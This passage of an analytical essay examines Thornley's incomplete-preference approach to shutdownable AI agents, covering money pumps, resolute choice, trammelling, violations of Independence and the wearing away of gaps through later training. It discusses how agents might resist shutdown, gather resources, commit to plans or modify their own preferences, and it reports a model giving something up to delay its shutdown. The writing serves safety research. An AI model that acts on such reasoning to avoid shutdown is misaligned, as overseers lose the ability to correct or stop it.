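Thornley answers the money pump for completeness with *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent can refuse ever to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading mint with chips for pistachio, it then refuses to trade the pistachio for plain mint. It can therefore keep its gaps without ending up with something it likes less than what it started with.

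Gustafsson and others think this is irrational, because a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that it hardly matters whether his agents are irrational in this sense. It is clearly possible to make a plan and stick to it, and if developers can train agents to do so, money pumps give those agents no reason to complete their preferences.

An agent needs memory to follow the policy, and sometimes foresight. If the shop is about to run out of everything except plain mint, and will take back the pistachio, an agent that swaps away its mint with chips can no longer keep to the policy, so it has to notice this before it swaps. DReST doesn't train either skill, since it rewards agents for choosing at random without knowing what they chose in earlier runs. Developers would have to train these skills separately or trust that competent agents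 will learn them anyway.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalizes this kind of reply. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. An agent with both properties is *invulnerable*.

His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. The agent first narrows its options to the plans that are acceptable to it now. It may then choose any of these that wasn't worse, by its own preferences, than another such plan at an earlier point. At the start of the ice cream pump, the agent can keep the mint with chips, swap it for pistachio and stop, or swap again for plain mint. The last plan is worse than the first, so the agent drops it and picks either of the others. If it now has pistachio, plain mint is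 still acceptable when considered alone, but the agent remembers that the plan leading to it was worse than keeping the chips, so it stops at pistachio.

Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid dominated plans in a wide range of cases. Their preferences don't need to be transitive, but they can't form a cycle that includes a strict preference. When outcomes are certain, the agent only needs to look ahead at each step and choose afresh. When outcomes are uncertain, this still works as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That condition could easily fail for shutdown, because people might read an agent's plans and press the button if they dislike what it would do next. Petersen's result for such cases requires the agent to reason backwards from its final choices to its present one.

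Wentworth accepted part of this in a comment on the post. He agreed that the problem he had described arises with one particular decision rule and that others exist, and he was reasonably optimistic about overcoming it. He added that a different rule isn't automatically enough, because an agent can have gaps in the preferences it reasons with and still behave as though it had none when people offer it ways to affect the button.

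### When repeated choices fill the gaps

This possibility is called *trammelling*. An agent that has turned down mint with chips for pistachio will from then on choose pistachio over plain mint. It acts as though it preferred pistachio, although it started with a gap between the two. As it turns down more options, it might come to behave just like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen, in a section written with Eric Chen, argues that this is harmless when the agent knew about its later choices from the start. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. But it could equally have started toward the water, so its behaviour along the way doesn't show that it prefers hay.

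Gillen thinks that incompleteness of this kind is useless. If designers would be happy with any of several complete sets of preferences, they could pick one at random and give it to an agent. Petersen's rule just lets the agent make that pick itself before it starts acting. Gillen's objection is serious when the gap concerns hay and water, but it has less force against Thornley's agents. Their designers want an agent that ignores the odds of each length of life, and no ordinary maximiser with preferences over whole lives does that in general.

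The mule argument also doesn't apply when the agent meets options it had never considered. Petersen proves limits on how much completion can occur in such cases. However many choices the agent faces, its preferences over some sets of options will remain incomplete. If new options keep appearing, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how much completion can occur. For an agent with length gaps, that number could be very large, since for each possible length there is at least one life that the agent can't compare with the others. The limit might therefore allow a good deal of trammelling. Thornley has said that an agent's preferences could become complete in practice once it has turned down a wide enough range of options, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

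His main answer is that trammelling would not make agents resist shutdown anyway. It can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. In the paperclip case, a neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, so there is no gap between the two actions for repeated choices to turn into a preference.

One objection is that the agent does have a gap between the *outcomes*, such as a short life with 1 paperclip and a long life with 2, and might resist shutdown if it learned to prefer the long life. Thornley says this would require a strange sequence of events. The agent would first have to choose between a certain short life and a certain long one, and later face a choice in which both lengths were possible again. The probability of one length would have to rise from zero, so he doesn't expect competent agents to be in this position. He offered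 the argument as new thinking and wasn't yet confident in it.

A reader questioned Thornley's assumption that controlling the button requires the agent to give something up in the short life as well as the long one. The agent may have idle moments with nothing better to do, or the button may need maintenance and stop working if the agent leaves it alone. The reader also pointed out that this sacrifice may only make a trammelled plan no better than the alternative, without making it worse, in which case Neutrality permits the plan.

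The figures for Wentworth's commitment illustrate this second doubt. If a poor result is worth 2, a good result 5 and a pressed button 3, and the pressed and unpressed cases count as short and long lives, then long lives are worth an average of (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5)/0.5 = 3.2 without the commitment and (0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.5 = 4.4 with it. If making the commitment lowers the value of either life by 0.1, the agent's average rises from 3.2 to 4.3 in a long life and falls from 3 to 2.9 in a short one. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and a neutral+ agent with equal weights makes the commitment. Thornley's answer rules out an agent that simply gives up value for a longer life, but not one that gives up value to arrange which of its lives are long.

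### What Thornley's answer protects

Thornley and his critics discuss trammelling as a threat to shutdown. None of them has argued for the consequences for resource gathering described below, which are inferred from the earlier examples.

On this answer, the agent protects the preferences it already has, so the outcome depends on which preferences those are. In the earlier choice, for example, working gives 1 unit in a short life and 3 in a long one, while gathering resources gives 0 and 2 + d, respectively.

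| Extra output d | What a neutral agent prefers | What a neutral+ agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | working | working |
| More than 1 but less than 2 | neither | working |
| More than 2 | neither | gathering |

When d is 1 or less, gathering never helps at either length, and trammelling cannot make it attractive. This includes gathering whose only use is to delay shutdown. When d is larger, an agent with only Neutrality has no settled preference, and repeated choices might settle it either way. A neutral+ agent with equal weights does have a settled preference, but it prefers gathering once d exceeds 2. Thornley's answer then makes that preference as secure as the willingness to shut down.

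So under length gaps, useful resource gathering was never something the agent preferred to avoid, and his answer can't restrain it.

Resource gaps, which separate outcomes by how many resources the agent holds, are more promising here. In the main example, the agent already prefers keeping still to gathering, just as a neutral agent with length gaps prefers allowing shutdown. The second step of Thornley's argument seems to carry over too. Trammelling could make the agent start gathering only if the agent first had to choose between certain poverty and certain wealth, and later treated both as possible.

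But this protects only as much restraint as the resource gap produced. It also protects any preference for gathering that the agent has despite the gap, as when wealth is a by-product of its best plan. It doesn't cover standing orders, which have the same structure as the commitment in Gillen's example.

Losing its resource gaps would also change an agent's behavior more than losing its length gaps. In the choice between working and gathering, losing the length gaps would add only the cases where d is between about 0.22 and 2, though the agent would also take the chance of shutdown into account again when gathering was risky. In the choice about keeping still, an agent with a resource gap does not gather even if high holdings add 5,000 units. Without the gap, it would gather for a small fraction of that.

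### The problem with Independence

Thornley expects a neutral+ agent to face only same-length lotteries once it is in use. If so, nobody could use the options it faces to build a money pump that exploits its incomplete preferences. But neutral agents also violate *Independence*, another standard axiom of expected utility theory, and this does affect their choices in use.

Independence means that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it also prefers a gamble on X or Z to a gamble on Y or Z, where both gambles give the same chance of Z. The rationale is that Z is common to both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the preference. Thornley uses three lotteries to prove that the agent violates Independence. X gives the agent a 20% chance of a long life. Y raises this to 80% but lowers output in the long life by one unit, so choosing Y over X is a way of resisting shutdown. Z gives a long life with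 a total output of 1 for certain.

| Lottery | Total in a short life | Average in a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 1 | 1.83 | 0.6 |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 1 | 2.78 | 0.9 |

X is as good as Y in a short life and better in a long one, so a neutral agent prefers X. But if a coin toss will bring either Z or one of these two lotteries, the agent prefers that lottery to be Y. Z's long lives are all poor, and Y produces four times as many good long lives as X, so with Y the poor ones lower the average quality of a long life less.

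Now suppose the toss will give the agent either Z or a choice between X and Y. Before the toss, the agent wants to be the kind that will choose Y, but if the choice comes up, it chooses X. Someone could exploit this. With equal weights on the two lengths, a neutral+ agent that plans to take X would give up as much as 0.47 units in either life to switch to a plan to take Y. If the toss then gave it the choice, it would give up as much as half a unit in either life to switch back to X. It would then have its original plan again, having given up units twice.

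An agent that looked ahead would see that it would change its mind, and wouldn't pay for the first exchange. But it would be stuck with a plan it now likes less, which would give it a reason to modify itself to prefer Y when the time comes. An agent that did this would resist shutdown whenever resisting led to Y and allowing shutdown led to X.

Thornley raises this concern and answers it much as he answers managing the news. He expects that agents will find it difficult and resource-intensive to modify their own preferences, and that the least demanding method will be easy to notice. This is less reassuring for an agent that has gathered a lot of computing power, or one whose ordinary job includes training models. Such an agent might find it easy to modify itself, and a training run would not look unusual.

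Petersen's theorems don't remove the problem, because they don't cover neutral agents facing uncertain choices. For such choices, the theorems represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, like the committee that disagreed about ice cream, and use the expected utility under each function. An agent that prefers one lottery to another only when every function favours it satisfies Independence. A neutral agent violates Independence, so it can't be represented this way, and it changes its mind after the coin toss, which the theorems rule out for the agents they cover.

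Thornley relies on resolute choice to defend gaps against money pumps, but an agent that always sticks to its plans doesn't need a robot or new preferences. It plans before the toss to take Y, and if the choice comes up, it follows that plan and so resists shutdown. Gillen made the same point about his own example, in which a resolute agent commits to shutting down after bad luck. Thornley replied that an agent has to give something up to make a commitment, but this agent can commit without giving anything up.

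A more limited kind of resoluteness would avoid this. The agent would use its memory only to choose between options when it currently prefers neither, as Petersen's rule does, and would drop a plan if it came to prefer something else. It would then refuse plain mint after giving up its mint with chips, and would still take X after the toss. It would avoid the first money pump and would not resist shutdown, but it would still have a reason to modify itself. Developers seem to have to choose between an agent that carries out plans to resist shutdown and one that would like to be able to carry out such plans.

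The same choice arises for resource gaps, probably more often, because an ordinary business gets news about demand all the time, while an agent may seldom get news that makes one particular lifespan much more valuable. A fully resolute agent wouldn't need to place a standing order for servers, since it could decide in advance to buy them if demand was strong and then do so.

### Wearing away through later training

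An agent could also lose its gaps without choosing to. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and they continue to train it after deployment. Little of that training is likely to reward an agent for choosing at random.

Thornley notes that when an agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one optimal course of action involves no randomness. Ordinary rewards therefore never *require* a gap. Wentworth suspected that no single-number reward could produce one. DReST overcomes this limitation, at least for random choice, but once developers stop using it, the reward no longer encourages the agent to choose randomly.

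Random choice may also be unusually easy to train away. Suppose that an agent chooses a long life with probability p, and that later training gives Δ more reward for a long life than for a short one. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for two options, the average push toward the long life is proportional to

p(1 − p) × Δ.

If the agent chooses at random, p is 0.5 and the push is 0.25Δ. If it habitually chooses the short life and picks the long one only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.01Δ. Training therefore acts about 25 times as strongly on the random agent, because it keeps trying both lengths and so gets evidence about which earns more reward, while the habitual agent rarely does. This calculation assumes an idealised learner, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect a gap to last as well as an ordinary habit.

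*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports a related result from reinforcement learning on language agents. One version of its reward gave no credit for a behaviour called anticipation in one type of task and too little in another. The researchers say the outcome shows that a reward is a specification, because training fulfilled the reward rather than breaking or gaming it. They conclude that "behaviors are not preserved by default" under a reward with several terms. They fixed the problem by raising the bonus for anticipation and applying it in both types of task. Training was short, with 50 steps of 144 attempts each.

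Anticipation is unrelated to shutdown, and the experiment didn't instil a disposition and then test whether unrelated training removed it. So it supports only the general point that developers should expect to keep rewarding a behaviour they want to keep. Cullen and colleagues' experiments are closer in subject, but they tested what models had learned from DReST, not how long it lasted. They do show that ordinary rewards tend to lower NEUTRALITY when a prompt offers a choice of lengths, since ordinary training lowered it in all four models in the October experiments.

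How much later training erodes an agent's gaps depends on the training tasks. Tasks that never let the agent affect when it shuts down put no direct pressure on length gaps. But many long tasks have a time limit, and an agent that runs out of time may get no reward. If it can ask for an extension or avoid setting off whatever ends the run, training will reward it for doing so. Resource gaps would face pressure from far more tasks, because so many involve acquiring things.

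Erosion would also undermine Thornley's answer to recklessness, which is that people can retrain a neutral agent each time they find a new fault. Retraining works only if POST survives every round. If POST had an independent 95% chance of surviving each round, it would have about a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

Developers could reduce the risk by mixing DReST tasks into all later training, which would keep rewarding the gaps. They could also test for the gaps after every round. The tests would have to include offers to delay shutdown if the agent gives something up, with a benefit large enough to tempt an agent whose gaps had started to close. Measuring how randomly the agent chooses between lengths wouldn't be enough, because a model can choose randomly and still give something up to delay its shutdown, as Gemma did.
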